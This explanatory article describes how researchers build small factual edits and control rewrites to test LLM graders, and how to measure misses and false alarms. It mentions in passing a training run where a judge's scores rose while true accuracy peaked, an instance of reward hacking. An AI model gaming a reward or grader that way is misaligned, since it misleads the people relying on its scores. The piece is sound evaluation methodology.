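# Small factual edits as tests of language-model graders: why a swapped date, name or place can go unnoticed

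## What a small factual edit is and what a grader is asked to do with it

A minimal factual edit makes a true statement false by changing one or a few words. Researchers use such edits to test graders, which are models that score or label a text for correctness. A grader that consists of a language model and a written prompt is also called an LLM (large language model) judge. A grader that accepts the true text should mark down the edited one, but often it does not.

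Take one true sentence of 22 words:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel.

Change Warsaw to Kraków and the birthplace is wrong. Change 1903 to 1911 and the prize is wrong, although 1911 is a real date in Curie's life, the year of a second Nobel, in chemistry. Change Becquerel to Poincaré, a French contemporary who never won a Nobel, and one of the winners is wrong. All three versions read as smoothly as the original. Now compare a version that alters the wording and keeps the facts:

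> Becquerel and the Curies were joint winners of the physics Nobel for 1903; Marie, a native of Warsaw, entered the world in 1867.

| Version | Original words kept (of 22) | Neighbouring word pairs kept (of 21) | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place swap: Warsaw to Kraków | 21 | 19 | No |
| Date swap: 1903 to 1911 | 21 | 19 | No |
| Name swap: Becquerel to Poincaré | 21 | 20 | No |
| Rewrite with the same facts | 10 | 1 | Yes |

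Seven of the ten words that survive in the rewrite are names, years and subject words that a true version can hardly do without. Every false version therefore scores higher than the true one on word overlap. The same happens with real scoring tools. ROUGE, a long-established measure for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which two variants of ROUGE sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more planted errors. Word overlap can also score a correct short answer too low. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same thing in context but have a word-overlap score of zero. Such failures are a large part of why evaluators turned to language models, which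 can recognise the same meaning in different wordings.

Each false version is a negative example, a text that a correct grader should reject or score lower than the original. The original and one false version make a minimal pair because they differ only in the planted error. The true rewrite is a control rewrite, which a correct grader should not mark down. A grader makes a miss when it fails to mark down a negative example, and a false alarm when it marks down a correct text or a control rewrite. When the grader gives scores instead of labels, the direction of the change determines the result, so an edited answer that drops from 9 to 7 is a catch and one that stays at 9 is a miss.

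The method grew out of work on automatic summaries. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) corrupted news sentences by rule to train a checker called FactCC. By 2024, researchers were using the method to test LLM judges. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted errors in long answers and measured whether judges lowered their scores. The newest sets are far larger. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built about 42,000 pairs in English and Chinese, covering factual texts and the working records of AI agents.

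### Four ways to set the task

How hard it is to notice Kraków depends on what else the grader receives.

In the simplest set-up, the grader receives a question and a single answer and returns a score. Doddapaneni and colleagues write this as f(P, I, A) → score, where P is the grading prompt, I the question and A the answer. Some variants add a scoring guide or require an explanation before the score. The input doesn't show where Curie came from, so the grader must grade from memory, relying on what it learned in training.

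Some edits, unlike the Curie ones, contradict the surrounding text. In an example from Gharsallah and colleagues, an edit changes the date the Declaration of Independence was adopted from July 4 to August 5, 1776, but a later sentence still puts the vote for independence two days earlier, on July 2. A careful reader could catch the contradiction without knowing any American history.

Besides gaps in the grader's memory, a broad prompt can keep a factual error from affecting the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a template that has the judge rate helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together on one scale from 1 to 10. A wrong city doesn't affect clarity and barely affects helpfulness, so the score may hardly change even if the grader spots the error. Qiu and colleagues address a different problem, which is that the grader may not know the fact. They allow "uncertain"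 as a verdict and give it half a mark because they consider admitting ignorance better than guessing wrong.

Graders can also choose between two answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines this pairwise set-up as a mapping from an instruction and two responses to one of the two responses; other versions permit a tie. If the responses form a minimal pair, the grader doesn't have to find the suspicious word, only to decide between Warsaw and Kraków. That decision still depends on memory, and a grader with no information about Curie will get it right half the time by guessing. In ordinary use, the two answers usually come from separate attempts at the question and differ in most of their words, so the comparison doesn't single out the city.

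Giving the grader a reference answer, one known to be correct, changes the task more. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write the verdict as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference and c the candidate answer. The correct word is now in the prompt, so the grader can compare Kraków with Warsaw instead of recalling Warsaw. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that references raise agreement with human preferences by about six percentage points on average when open models score one answer at a time.

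A reference answer helps only with the facts it contains. "Warsaw, 1867" exposes the place swap but not the date swap, which concerns the prize. Someone also has to decide how closely an answer must match the reference. The judge prompt in *TruthRL* (2025) accepts a number only if it "almost exactly matches" the true one, whereas *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) specifies ranges, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe. A judge may also not follow the reference. Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that many judges relied on their own knowledge instead, though GPT-5 did so much less than most.

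In the remaining set-up, the grader also receives a source document that the graded text is supposed to agree with. The correct word is probably in the document, but the grader has to find it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with documents of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This set-up also changes what counts as correct. Kryściński and colleagues distinguish fact checking, which tests a claim against all available knowledge, from consistency checking, which tests it against a document that may itself be wrong. If the source gives Kraków as Curie's birthplace, a summary that says Kraków is consistent and one that says Warsaw is not. If the source never mentions a birthplace, it supports neither. Anyone who builds a negative example therefore has to know which set-up it is for, because the same edited sentence can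 be an error in one and a faithful summary in another.

### Where graders work, and what one missed date costs

Benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, rely heavily on graders. All four parts of the suite that Cheng and colleagues describe use automated judges. If a grader misses one wrong date in a quiz where each question has a single answer, it marks one wrong answer as correct. On a set of 1,000 questions, that raises the score by a tenth of a percentage point, so such misses matter only if they are frequent.

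Dates are common enough in factual questions that a grader's habit of accepting wrong ones can noticeably change a model's score. Haas and colleagues report that 32.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a widely used factual quiz from OpenAI, ask for a date, and another 24.1% ask for a person's name. If a model gets half of the date questions wrong and the grader accepts one in ten of those wrong dates, the model's score rises by about 1.6 points. That is more than the 0.3 points that separated second place from third in the December 2025 results from Cheng and colleagues.

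Grading rules alone can change a score by that much. When Haas and colleagues rewrote the numeric reference answers as acceptable ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4%.

A single wrong date can make a longer answer count as inaccurate. On the image questions in Cheng and colleagues' suite, an answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of them. One answer identified a Mexican locomotive correctly but dated it to 1945, while the human-written fact list gave 1949, and the judge marked a contradiction. If the judge had accepted 1945 as consistent with the list, the whole answer would have passed the contradiction check.

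When a grader misses a factual error during training, it can teach the model that error as well as distort a score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a grader rewards each one, and an update makes the rewarded answers more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the update depends on how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight answers to "When did Marie Curie's life begin?" and two of them are right. With correct grading, each right answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the grader accepts a single wrong year, that answer goes from −0.58 to +1.29, the same value that the two right answers now receive, so the model learns the false date as readily as the true one.

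The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write code while flipping test results at random for whole groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average result stayed within one percentage point of clean training, though the uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of nearly three. Learning survives because flipping a share p of groups multiplies the expected signal by (1 − 2p), so at 20% the signal is weaker but still points the right way. This is weak evidence about swapped dates, because the errors in the experiment were random and fresh on every pass, and Plesner and colleagues say they did not model persistent blind spots. A grader that overlooks swapped years makes the same error in the same direction each time, so its errors don't average out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates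 Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of the general danger, a run in which an LLM judge's scores climbed steeply while true accuracy peaked early.

Some rewards use claim splitting, which breaks a text into single statements and checks each one separately. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, uses such checks to penalise false claims, so a false date that the check misses is not penalised. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward that counts every supported claim, even irrelevant filler, so a false date that passes the check earns credit.

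Checks on summaries and on answers built from retrieved documents affect ordinary readers most directly. Kryściński and colleagues found that summarisation models most often made mistakes with names, numbers and pronouns. One article dated the development of the game Space Invaders to the late 1970s, but the model's summary gave 1970. If a checker misses that error, the reader gets a wrong year that appears to have been checked.

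For retrieved answers, Gharsallah and colleagues describe a measure in RAGAS, a widely used tool, that splits an answer into claims and compares them with a correct answer. The Curie sentence yields roughly five claims: the place, the birth year, the prize and the two co-winners. Changing the place to Kraków should lower the share of correct claims to 0.8. If the grader misses the change, the share stays at 1.0, the score for a fully correct answer.

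### Two demands that must hold together

Semantic sensitivity is the degree to which a grader's output changes when the meaning changes and stays the same when only the wording does. For the Curie sentence, this means a lower score for the Kraków version and an unchanged score for the control rewrite. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tests for both. Its discriminative tests rewrite a response so that the correct verdict flips, and its consistency tests paraphrase the response, reformat it or change its length while keeping the content.

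A grader can easily meet either demand alone, by rejecting every answer to catch all edits or accepting every answer to avoid false alarms. Exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it repeats the reference word for word, also meets only one demand. It catches all three Curie edits but rejects the true rewrite. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's recall of facts. Accuracy on one question set rose from 30% to 46% when an LLM judge supplied the reward, but only to 32% with exact matching, because it rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

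Real judges tend either to miss errors or to raise false alarms. When Dev and colleagues edited transcripts of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 was more inclined to miss planted violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more inclined to flag transcripts that had none. Each test used only sixteen transcripts, so these results are tentative. Gharsallah and colleagues tested only planted errors, but they concede that a full account of a grader needs both kinds of test, because a measure can track factual damage closely and still score a text higher for empty filler sentences.

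A single score can measure both whether a grader catches faults and whether it avoids flagging correct answers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of whether judges notice that a cited clause is no longer in force, subtracts the rate of false alarms on matched correct answers from the rate of faults caught for the right reason. A judge that flags every clause as out of force scores zero (100% minus 100%), as does a judge that flags none.

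## Building the edited examples

Counts of misses and false alarms are reliable only if the labels are. If an edited answer happens to be true, a grader that correctly accepts it is scored as missing an error. A grader can also get credit for catching an error without knowing the fact if the edit leaves an obvious oddity. Builders guard against both problems by choosing the fact and its replacement, changing every mention, checking that the result is false, and adding a control rewrite.

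### Choosing the fact

An edit meant to test a grader that marks answers to questions should change the fact the question asks about. If the question is where Marie Curie was born, changing a date from 1903 to 1911 adds an error but leaves the answer right. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) make this a formal requirement in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, which studies judges that compare answers with source passages. They edit only "answer-causal" claims, meaning claims whose change would change the answer. For a question about how the basketball player Caitlin Clark's debut affected league attendance, they changed a 48% rise to 35% in the passages. Models then wrote answers from the altered text, so the false answers read like ordinary model output, and the judges compared those answers with the original passages.

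In a long document, finding the fact is a separate task from editing it. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, made false web pages to test whether models that search the web can resist misleading evidence. For part of the set, they first had a language model copy out the paragraph or table rows containing the answer, ignoring reference titles, navigation menus and recommended articles. They then used another prompt to request the edit.

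A summary doesn't come with a question that narrows the choice of which fact to change. To train FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues drew a random sentence from a news article and changed a random name or number in it. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, made a swapped version of a reference summary for every named entity in it, to train summarisation models to prefer faithful text. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), a team at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, started with real mistakes. They sorted 234 published corrections and picked seven kinds of error that were common and that a program could imitate by replacing words, including errors in names, dates, numbers and units. They left out confusions between related terms, such as writing "sales" for "operating profit", because replacing such words often didn't make the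 text false.

Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, instead told their models not to change dates, numbers or names. They discarded any date, number or antonym changes the models made anyway, because they considered such edits too easy to detect. That view fits their set-up, where the judge can check a swapped year against the source document, but a judge that grades from memory has no document to check. We can therefore learn little about swapped dates from their benchmark, although their way of applying an edit also works for dates.

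### Choosing the replacement

Kryściński and colleagues took each replacement from the source article. They put people, places and institutions in one group and dates and all other numbers in another, then swapped at random within each group. This method needs only a program that recognises names and numbers, and because the replacement already appears in the source, a checker can't detect the edit just by looking for words that are missing from it. But the rule lets a place replace a person. In one training sentence, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

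Cao and Wang replaced an entity with another of the same type from the article. One edit changed the place where rescuers found an owl from the Welsh county of Flintshire to Bettisfield. Because these swaps could only use names already in the article, they also used mask-and-fill, in which they blanked out the entity and BART, a model trained to restore missing text, filled the gap. This changed the owl's location to "a field in South Yorkshire". They generated three replacements per entity and kept those that introduced a name absent from both the article and the reference summary. BART wasn't given the article, so its text could drift off topic and become easy to spot. In another variant, a summariser rewrote everything from the chosen entity onward. The result followed the article more closely but changed far too much for a minimal pair.

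Iwamoto and colleagues also had a model fill in blanked-out names, and kept a suggestion only if a name recogniser put it in the same class as the original: person, organisation, job title, location or country. Their program replaced a number with a random one that had as many digits, and a year with another at most five years away. These rules are easy to apply, but they control the form of the replacement more than its plausibility, so 100 can become 999.

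A replacement of the same type as the original can still be absurd. Lee and colleagues, who swapped reference answers instead of the answers under test, compared random replacements of the same type with plausible ones from GPT-5. For a question about the best goalkeeper, random selection replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, while GPT-5 suggested Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They also varied fame separately, drawing replacements from the 50 people in a question set whose Wikipedia pages had the most views and the 50 whose pages had the fewest. The same method can be used to test whether a grader rejects famous wrong names more readily than obscure ones.

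A prompt can ask for plausibility directly. The one in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tells the model to pick a key entity, swap it for a related but incorrect one, and keep the sentence structure and tone identical. Applied to the Curie sentence, the various rules have different weaknesses:

| Rule | Possible result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any name from the same text (Kryściński and colleagues) | Curie was born in Henri Becquerel | Wrong type |
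| Same type from the same text (Cao and Wang) | No swap for Warsaw | The sentence names no other place |
| Mask-and-fill (Cao and Wang) | Curie was born in a village near Lyon | The filling may drift or be implausible |
| Year within five (Iwamoto and colleagues) | Curie shared the 1898 Nobel Prize | Three of the ten permitted years precede the first prizes, in 1901 |
| Plausible swap by a language model | Curie was born in Kraków | Someone must confirm that it is false |

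### Applying the change at every mention

Many facts appear more than once. In the 300 records that Selvam and Ghosh selected, the median edit required changes to two passages and the largest to fourteen. Only 108 of the records could be edited by changing a single passage. Iwamoto and colleagues handle literal repeats by replacing every occurrence of the target word.

Replacing only the stated fact leaves other facts that depend on it unchanged. If a biography says that Curie was born in 1867 and died in 1934 at the age of 66, changing her birth year to 1869 makes the age wrong. Selvam and Ghosh therefore have a model rewrite each passage that states or implies the claim and remove details that would reveal the original value. When they changed a verdict for the defence into one for the plaintiff, they also had to change the company's win to a loss and the rise in its share price to a fall.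 Even careful rewriting can leave a clue. The altered passage about Clark still gives the league's total attendance as 2,353,735, so anyone who knows the previous year's total can work out that the rise was 48%.

The builder must also decide whether a language model or a program makes the replacement. A model that rewrites the whole text may change other words as it copies. Thorat and colleagues use what they call executable edits, in which the model returns the exact string to replace, the new string and an explanation, and a program makes the substitution. The rest of the text stays unchanged.

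To see whether this also produced better edits, two of them inspected about 600 edits to summaries without knowing which method had made each one. With Claude 3 Opus, they judged 92% of executable edits to be narrow and controlled, against 97% of full rewrites, whose prompt let the model change at most five words. Executable edits did better on difficulty, with 49% judged controlled, false and complex, against 32% of full rewrites. A date swap isn't meant to be complex, so the main benefit of making it with an executable edit is the guarantee that nothing else has changed.

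In their minimal-edit prompt, Hu and colleagues ask a model for the smallest set of replacements that makes the document give one plausible wrong answer of the right type. Each string to replace must match the source word for word and occur there only once. If Warsaw appears twice, the model must quote enough surrounding words to tell the mentions apart, such as "born in Warsaw" and "returned to Warsaw". When the answer is a count or combines several facts, the model must include every dependent change needed to keep the document consistent. It may not alter the publication date unless that date is the answer, and it may not hint that the text is false. Code then applies the edits.

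An edit may need to change four words instead of one to keep the text consistent. The longer edit is better for testing a grader's memory, because a one-word edit that leaves a contradiction tests whether the grader can compare two sentences. Contradictory texts are still useful if the builder labels and scores them as a separate group.

### Checking that the result is false

Changing a word doesn't always change the meaning. Iwamoto and colleagues used a language model to suggest replacement names, and it sometimes suggested a different Japanese word for Europe. They had another language model judge whether each new name or antonym was an absolute synonym of the old word, and this filter removed about 20% of the generated data. When they then read the evaluation set by hand, they still found 30 texts with no error, and 75 in which clumsy grammar or the replacement itself revealed the error.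 Because 30 of the set's 1,100 edited texts contained no error, a grader with perfect knowledge would appear to miss almost 3% of the edits.

A check also has to suit the grader, which may compare a text with the source article or grade it from memory. Cao and Wang kept only fillings with a name that was new to the article, which established that the article didn't mention the name but not that the new statement was false. Their study of summarisation models found additions that were absent from the article but true, such as the first name Wayne for the footballer Rooney. A grader that checks against the article may mark down a text with such an addition, but one that grades from memory should not.

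Selvam and Ghosh use a language model and a search for leftover clues to apply five tests to each record:

- The replacement fits the grammar and is the right type of thing.
- A faithful answer to the question would change.
- Every rewritten passage supports the new value and none supports the old one.
- The old value and any telltale details are gone.
- The original passages contradict the new claim.

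Of the 300 selected records, 275 passed all five checks. These included 31 of 32 date edits, 93 of 103 entity edits, 56 of 64 number edits and 9 of 12 location edits, though 12 is too few to show that location edits are more likely to fail. One failed edit took a claim that two of the cryptocurrency Ethereum's 19 upgrades had notably moved its price and changed "two" to "seventeen". The question asked about benefits and risks for long-term investors, so a faithful answer would not have to change.

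Hu and colleagues first use code to check that each string occurred once, that the text changed, that the wrong answer differs from the reference, and that the old and new text score at least 0.90 for similarity in meaning. A separate model call must then confirm that the document supports only the wrong answer and that the relevant claims agree with one another. The call specifies a year, because a wrong answer to "who holds the record?" can become right later. If an edit fails, the generator receives the reason and tries again.

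A model used to check edits may have the same gaps in knowledge as the graders. Lee and colleagues had people review every swap, but they also kept only the replacements that all thirteen judges in their study had identified as wrong. This suited their aim of creating references that conflict with a judge's existing knowledge. In a test of missed errors, the same filter would remove the errors that graders overlook. Each edit should be checked by a person or against a trusted document, never by the grader under test.

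### Adding the control rewrite

Kryściński and colleagues made true rewrites by back-translation, using a translation system to turn a sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and then back into English. Cao and Wang tried back-translation, replacing words with synonyms, and replacing words with a language model's guesses, and found that back-translation preserved meaning best. They translated through German and kept a rewrite only if it introduced no new named entity.

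That filter catches an added name but not a lost or altered detail. In an example from Kryściński and colleagues, "the picture" that a prosecutor's office released became "photos", and bribery "charges" became "allegations". The rewrite is still labeled correct in the training data, although a strict grader could fairly reject it. Control rewrites therefore need to be checked, as edits do, but to confirm that the facts have not changed.

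Each rewrite should also have a false version. The FactCC procedure applies its swaps to both the original and the back-translated sentences, so reworded sentences appear among both the true and the false examples. For the Curie sentence, this gives four texts: the original, the original with Kraków, the rewrite, and the rewrite with Kraków. Comparing their scores shows whether a grader is penalizing unfamiliar wording, which lowers the scores of both rewrites, or the wrong city, which lowers the scores of both Kraków versions.

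Other true texts make weaker controls. Iwamoto and colleagues included 100 unedited articles, which can reveal false alarms on clean text but not on reworded text. Thorat and colleagues balanced their 2,121 false summaries with 2,120 true ones from an older benchmark. A different procedure produced the true summaries, so differences in style could help a judge tell the two groups apart.

### The EURECOM pipeline from A0 to A4

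At the French research institute EURECOM, Gharsallah and colleagues automated every step except the check that each result is false. Their pipeline turns one correct answer into five versions, from A0, which has no errors, to A4, which has the most:

1. A language model paraphrases the reference answer. This is A0, which can also serve as the control rewrite.
2. A parser marks phrases that are likely to carry facts, such as objects, numbers, and expressions of time and place. It skips grammatical subjects, to avoid drastic changes like turning "Maria left the room" into "Bob left the room".
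3. The program drops any phrase that shares a content word with the question.
4. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps a top share, such as 80%.
5. The program deals these phrases into four groups, each with a mixture of more and less important ones, and shuffles the groups.
6. A language model changes one group in A0 to make A1, another group in A1 to make A2, and so on up to A4.

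If the parser finds ten usable phrases, the program keeps eight and puts two in each of four groups. A1 then has two errors, A2 four, A3 six and A4 eight. In each round, square brackets mark the phrases to change and double curly braces mark those that must stay unchanged. The model is instructed to replace each phrase with another of the same kind, such as a gas with a gas or a country with a country, and to list two or three candidates before choosing. The team built 500 texts this way from 100 real Google questions, with answers mostly from Wikipedia.

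Because errors only accumulate, the builder knows the correct order of the five versions without asking anyone to score them. The design is less suited to minimal pairs. Only A0 and A1 come close to being one, and A1 often contains several errors. In an answer about the division of Korea, A1 shortens the Japanese occupation from 35 years to 25 and moves the dividing line from the 38th parallel to the 36th. Someone who wants a single error can run the last step on A0 with one bracketed phrase.

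#### The blind check against a human expert

People wrote every edit in BUMP, an earlier set of minimal pairs, because errors that a model writes may differ from those that people write. To test their pipeline, Gharsallah and colleagues had a human expert write the same five versions for 20 questions. Two evaluators then compared the expert's text with the pipeline's for every version except A0, a total of 80 pairs, without knowing which text was which. For each pair, they chose the text that better fitted the intended level of error, or accepted or rejected both.

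The team counted 82.5% of the pairs as ties, and the evaluators had opposite preferences on only two. The team scored a preference for the pipeline as +1, a preference for the expert as −1 and a tie as 0, and reports a mean of 0.125 with a lower bound of 0.025. It had decided beforehand to count anything above −0.1 as no worse than the expert. Both evaluators preferred the same text on nine pairs, six for the pipeline and three for the expert. If only these preferences are counted, the pipeline's lead falls to about 0.04.

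The evaluators agreed only a little more often than chance would predict. They made the same choice on 41 of the 80 pairs, or 51%, and 32 of those shared choices were "both are good". Given how often each evaluator used each option, chance alone would produce 45% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is therefore (0.513 − 0.450) / (1 − 0.450) = 0.113. Besides the 32 pairs that both evaluators marked "both are good", the 66 ties include 34 on which one evaluator accepted both texts and the other preferred one.

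With agreement this low, the check supports only the conclusion that neither source was so much worse that both evaluators regularly noticed. It can't show that a particular text has the right level of error. Evaluators who find it hard to tell texts apart will produce many ties, and ties make a "no worse" test easier to pass, whatever their cause. No one certified that each edited answer was false, either. The evaluators judged how well a text fit a level of error, and they had no instructions for edits that left the main fact unchanged. Anyone who uses the pipeline to build minimal pairs still has to check every label.

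#### The Declaration of Independence example

One A1 text has only one change, the edit mentioned earlier that moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The question is who the United States won its independence from, and the answer also includes the fact that the colonies were no longer under British rule.

The new date conflicts with the vote "two days earlier, on July 2" and with the holiday's name, still the Fourth of July, so a reader can catch the error without knowing the history. A2 changes the year to 1781 and "two days" to "several days", which barely helps. A3 moves the vote to August 2, so the two dates are now consistent, but the holiday keeps its name up to A4.

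The pipeline's rules make such contradictions likely. If two linked dates fall into different groups, the model has to change one while the braces keep the other fixed. The ban on changing a sentence's subject has a similar effect. In an answer about the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", the composer Stephen Foster becomes Henry Bishop in the first sentence, but the next sentence still begins "Foster composed the song" because Foster is its subject. Gharsallah and colleagues accept that such texts should count as rejects.

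Another defect of the August date is that it doesn't affect the answer. In A1 through A3 the colonies are still free of British rule, and only A4 changes "British" to "Spanish". A grader is therefore right to report that A1 answers the question correctly. For a minimal pair, the builder would do better to leave every date alone and change "British" to "French".

### How faulty examples show up in the results

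Faults in construction leave different traces in a grader's verdicts and explanations:

| Fault | Example | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement is also true | The US vice president's "total of 264" tie-breaking votes becomes "approximately 264" | Even the best graders accept the text | Look up the new statement, not just the old one |
| The edit misses the question | For "Who breaks a tie in the US Senate?", the constitutional article changes but the vice president stays | The score holds, and the explanation says that the question has the right answer | Answer the question from the edited text alone |
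| The replacement is the wrong type or implausible | "Charlton coach Bordeaux" | Even weak graders catch it | Ask someone without the relevant knowledge to find the error |
| A contradiction remains | Bishop creates the song and Foster composes it | The explanation cites the clash, not the true fact | Search for other mentions and for facts that depend on the changed one |
| Formatting gives the edit away | A leftover bracket, a doubled word or a disclaimer | The grader also rejects a true text with the same mark | Send an unchanged text through the same program |

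An edit that leaves a statement true is the hardest kind of faulty edit to recognise, because it looks like a difficult item. Thorat and colleagues found 60 supposedly false summaries that all of the more than 20 models they tested accepted. They attributed this to subtle errors, such as "potential client" becoming "new client". Some of these labels are open to dispute, so an item that every grader misses is worth rechecking before it is counted as a grader error.

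In their main illustration, they change Coriolanus from an "enemy" of the people to a "traitor" and label the result false because the source document doesn't support the stronger word. But in Shakespeare's play, a tribune calls him a traitor to the people, so the edited claim may be an error when checked against the excerpt and still be true when checked from memory of the play. The owl example has a similar problem. Bettisfield is in the historic county of Flintshire, so an owl found there may have been found in both places.

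Formatting clues can change results. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini the same documents in the same order, with and without web addresses. The fabricated pages had addresses such as totally-real-news.info. The model answered 43.1% of questions correctly with the addresses visible and 34.0% with them hidden. It was answering questions rather than grading, but a grader could use a stray mark in the same way. A builder can test for this by having the editing program replace "Warsaw" with "Warsaw". If the grader marks down the result, it is reacting to something other than the city.

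## Measuring whether a grader notices

Once the labels are right, the tester runs the grader on the originals, the edits and the control rewrites, counts its misses and false alarms, and turns the counts into rates. Researchers define these rates differently, and the choice of definition can change which grader looks best.

### The measures

Three rates describe a grader that judges one text at a time. The last two columns show results for graders that ignore the text.

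| Measure | Formula | Flags every text | Flags no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | misses ÷ edited texts | 0 | 1 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ control rewrites | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | (1 − miss rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The catch rate is one minus the miss rate. A language model may give the same text different scores on two runs, so some catches are luck. Lucky catches don't raise balanced accuracy, because the same variation also causes false alarms on the controls. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* uses the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which ranks graders in the same order because it equals (2 × balanced accuracy) − 1.

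For a grader that chooses between two texts, the basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the original. Many graders favour whichever text comes first, so the tester should show each pair in both orders. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, count a pair as correct only if the grader picks the better answer in both orders. A grader that always picks the first answer gets 50% on single verdicts and zero under this stricter rule. Random guessing gets 25% under the stricter rule, so a score of 40% is better than chance.

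Rank correlation applies to texts with growing numbers of errors, such as the A0 to A4 versions from the EURECOM pipeline. Spearman's coefficient is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's rank by severity and its rank by score. Suppose a grader gives the five versions 9, 9, 8, 6 and 3. It has missed the errors in A1, yet ρ is 0.97. A high rank correlation therefore shows that scores fall as errors accumulate, but it is weak evidence that the grader notices one wrong date.

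### A worked example

Imagine two graders tested on the same 200 edits and 200 control rewrites.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits caught | 150 (75%) | 110 (55%) |
| False alarms | 80 (40%) | 10 (5%) |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.75 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.675 | (0.55 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.75 |
| Precision when 2% of texts are wrong | 3.7% | 18.3% |

A tester who counted only catches would choose A, but B has the higher balanced accuracy.

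With 200 edits, the catch rates are still rough. The usual 95% confidence interval for B is 0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200), or about 48% to 62%. This formula assumes that the edits are independent, but ten edits of the same biography are not. To compare two graders on the same edits, the tester can use McNemar's test, which considers only the edits on which they disagree. As *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* points out, even when every disagreement favours the same grader, the test needs at least six disagreements to reach the 5% significance level (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031).

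Half the texts in this test are wrong, whereas in ordinary use most texts are right. Precision, the share of flagged texts that really are wrong, depends heavily on how common wrong texts are. For example, if 200 of 10,000 texts are wrong and grader A flags 150 of them along with 3,920 correct texts, its precision is 150 ÷ 4,070. If grader B flags 110 of the wrong texts and 490 correct ones, its precision is 110 ÷ 600. Someone who checks the flags by hand reads about 27 texts for each error found with A and between five and six with B. A finds 40 more errors than B but raises 3,430 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing an error is worse than raising about 86 false alarms.

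B's precision is also uncertain because it depends on only ten false alarms. Wilson's formula, which suits rates near zero, gives an interval of 2.7% to 9.0% for the false-alarm rate. At B's measured catch rate, its precision could then be from 11% to 29%. A tester who plans to use a grader on mostly correct texts should put any extra effort into control rewrites before adding more edits.

### Ranking a pair is easier than setting a pass mark

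A grader can rank every minimal pair correctly and still be useless for accepting or rejecting single texts. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) measured the two abilities separately. Crowd workers put one error into each news summary with as little editing as possible, which produced 889 pairs. For 693 of these, the worker had to make one of seven types of error. The first six types covered three kinds of mistake (a wrong action, a wrong entity, or a wrong time, duration or place), each with the wrong detail taken either from the source article or from outside it. The seventh was a pronoun or other reference that pointed to the wrong thing. For the remaining 196 pairs, workers could make any error.

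The first measure, consistency, is the share of pairs in which the false summary scores lower than its original. The second, ROC AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen original outscores a randomly chosen false summary, whichever articles they come from. Suppose a grader gives the original 0.9 and the false summary 0.8 in one pair, and 0.5 and 0.4 in another. Consistency is 100%, but the AUC is 0.75, because the original scores lower in one of the four possible pairings (0.5 against 0.8). No pass mark can separate the originals from the false summaries, because any mark that rejects the false summary at 0.8 also rejects the original at 0.5.

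Ma and colleagues tested twelve automatic scoring tools, most of them older than LLM judges. On the 693 pairs with assigned errors, the two measures gave very different rankings:

| Tool | Basis | Consistency (rank) | ROC AUC (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Probability of the summary given the article | 91.9% (1st) | 60.1% (5th) |
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers about the text | 84.0% (4th) | 71.5% (1st) |
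| Q² | Questions and answers about the text | 65.7% (11th) | 64.2% (2nd) |

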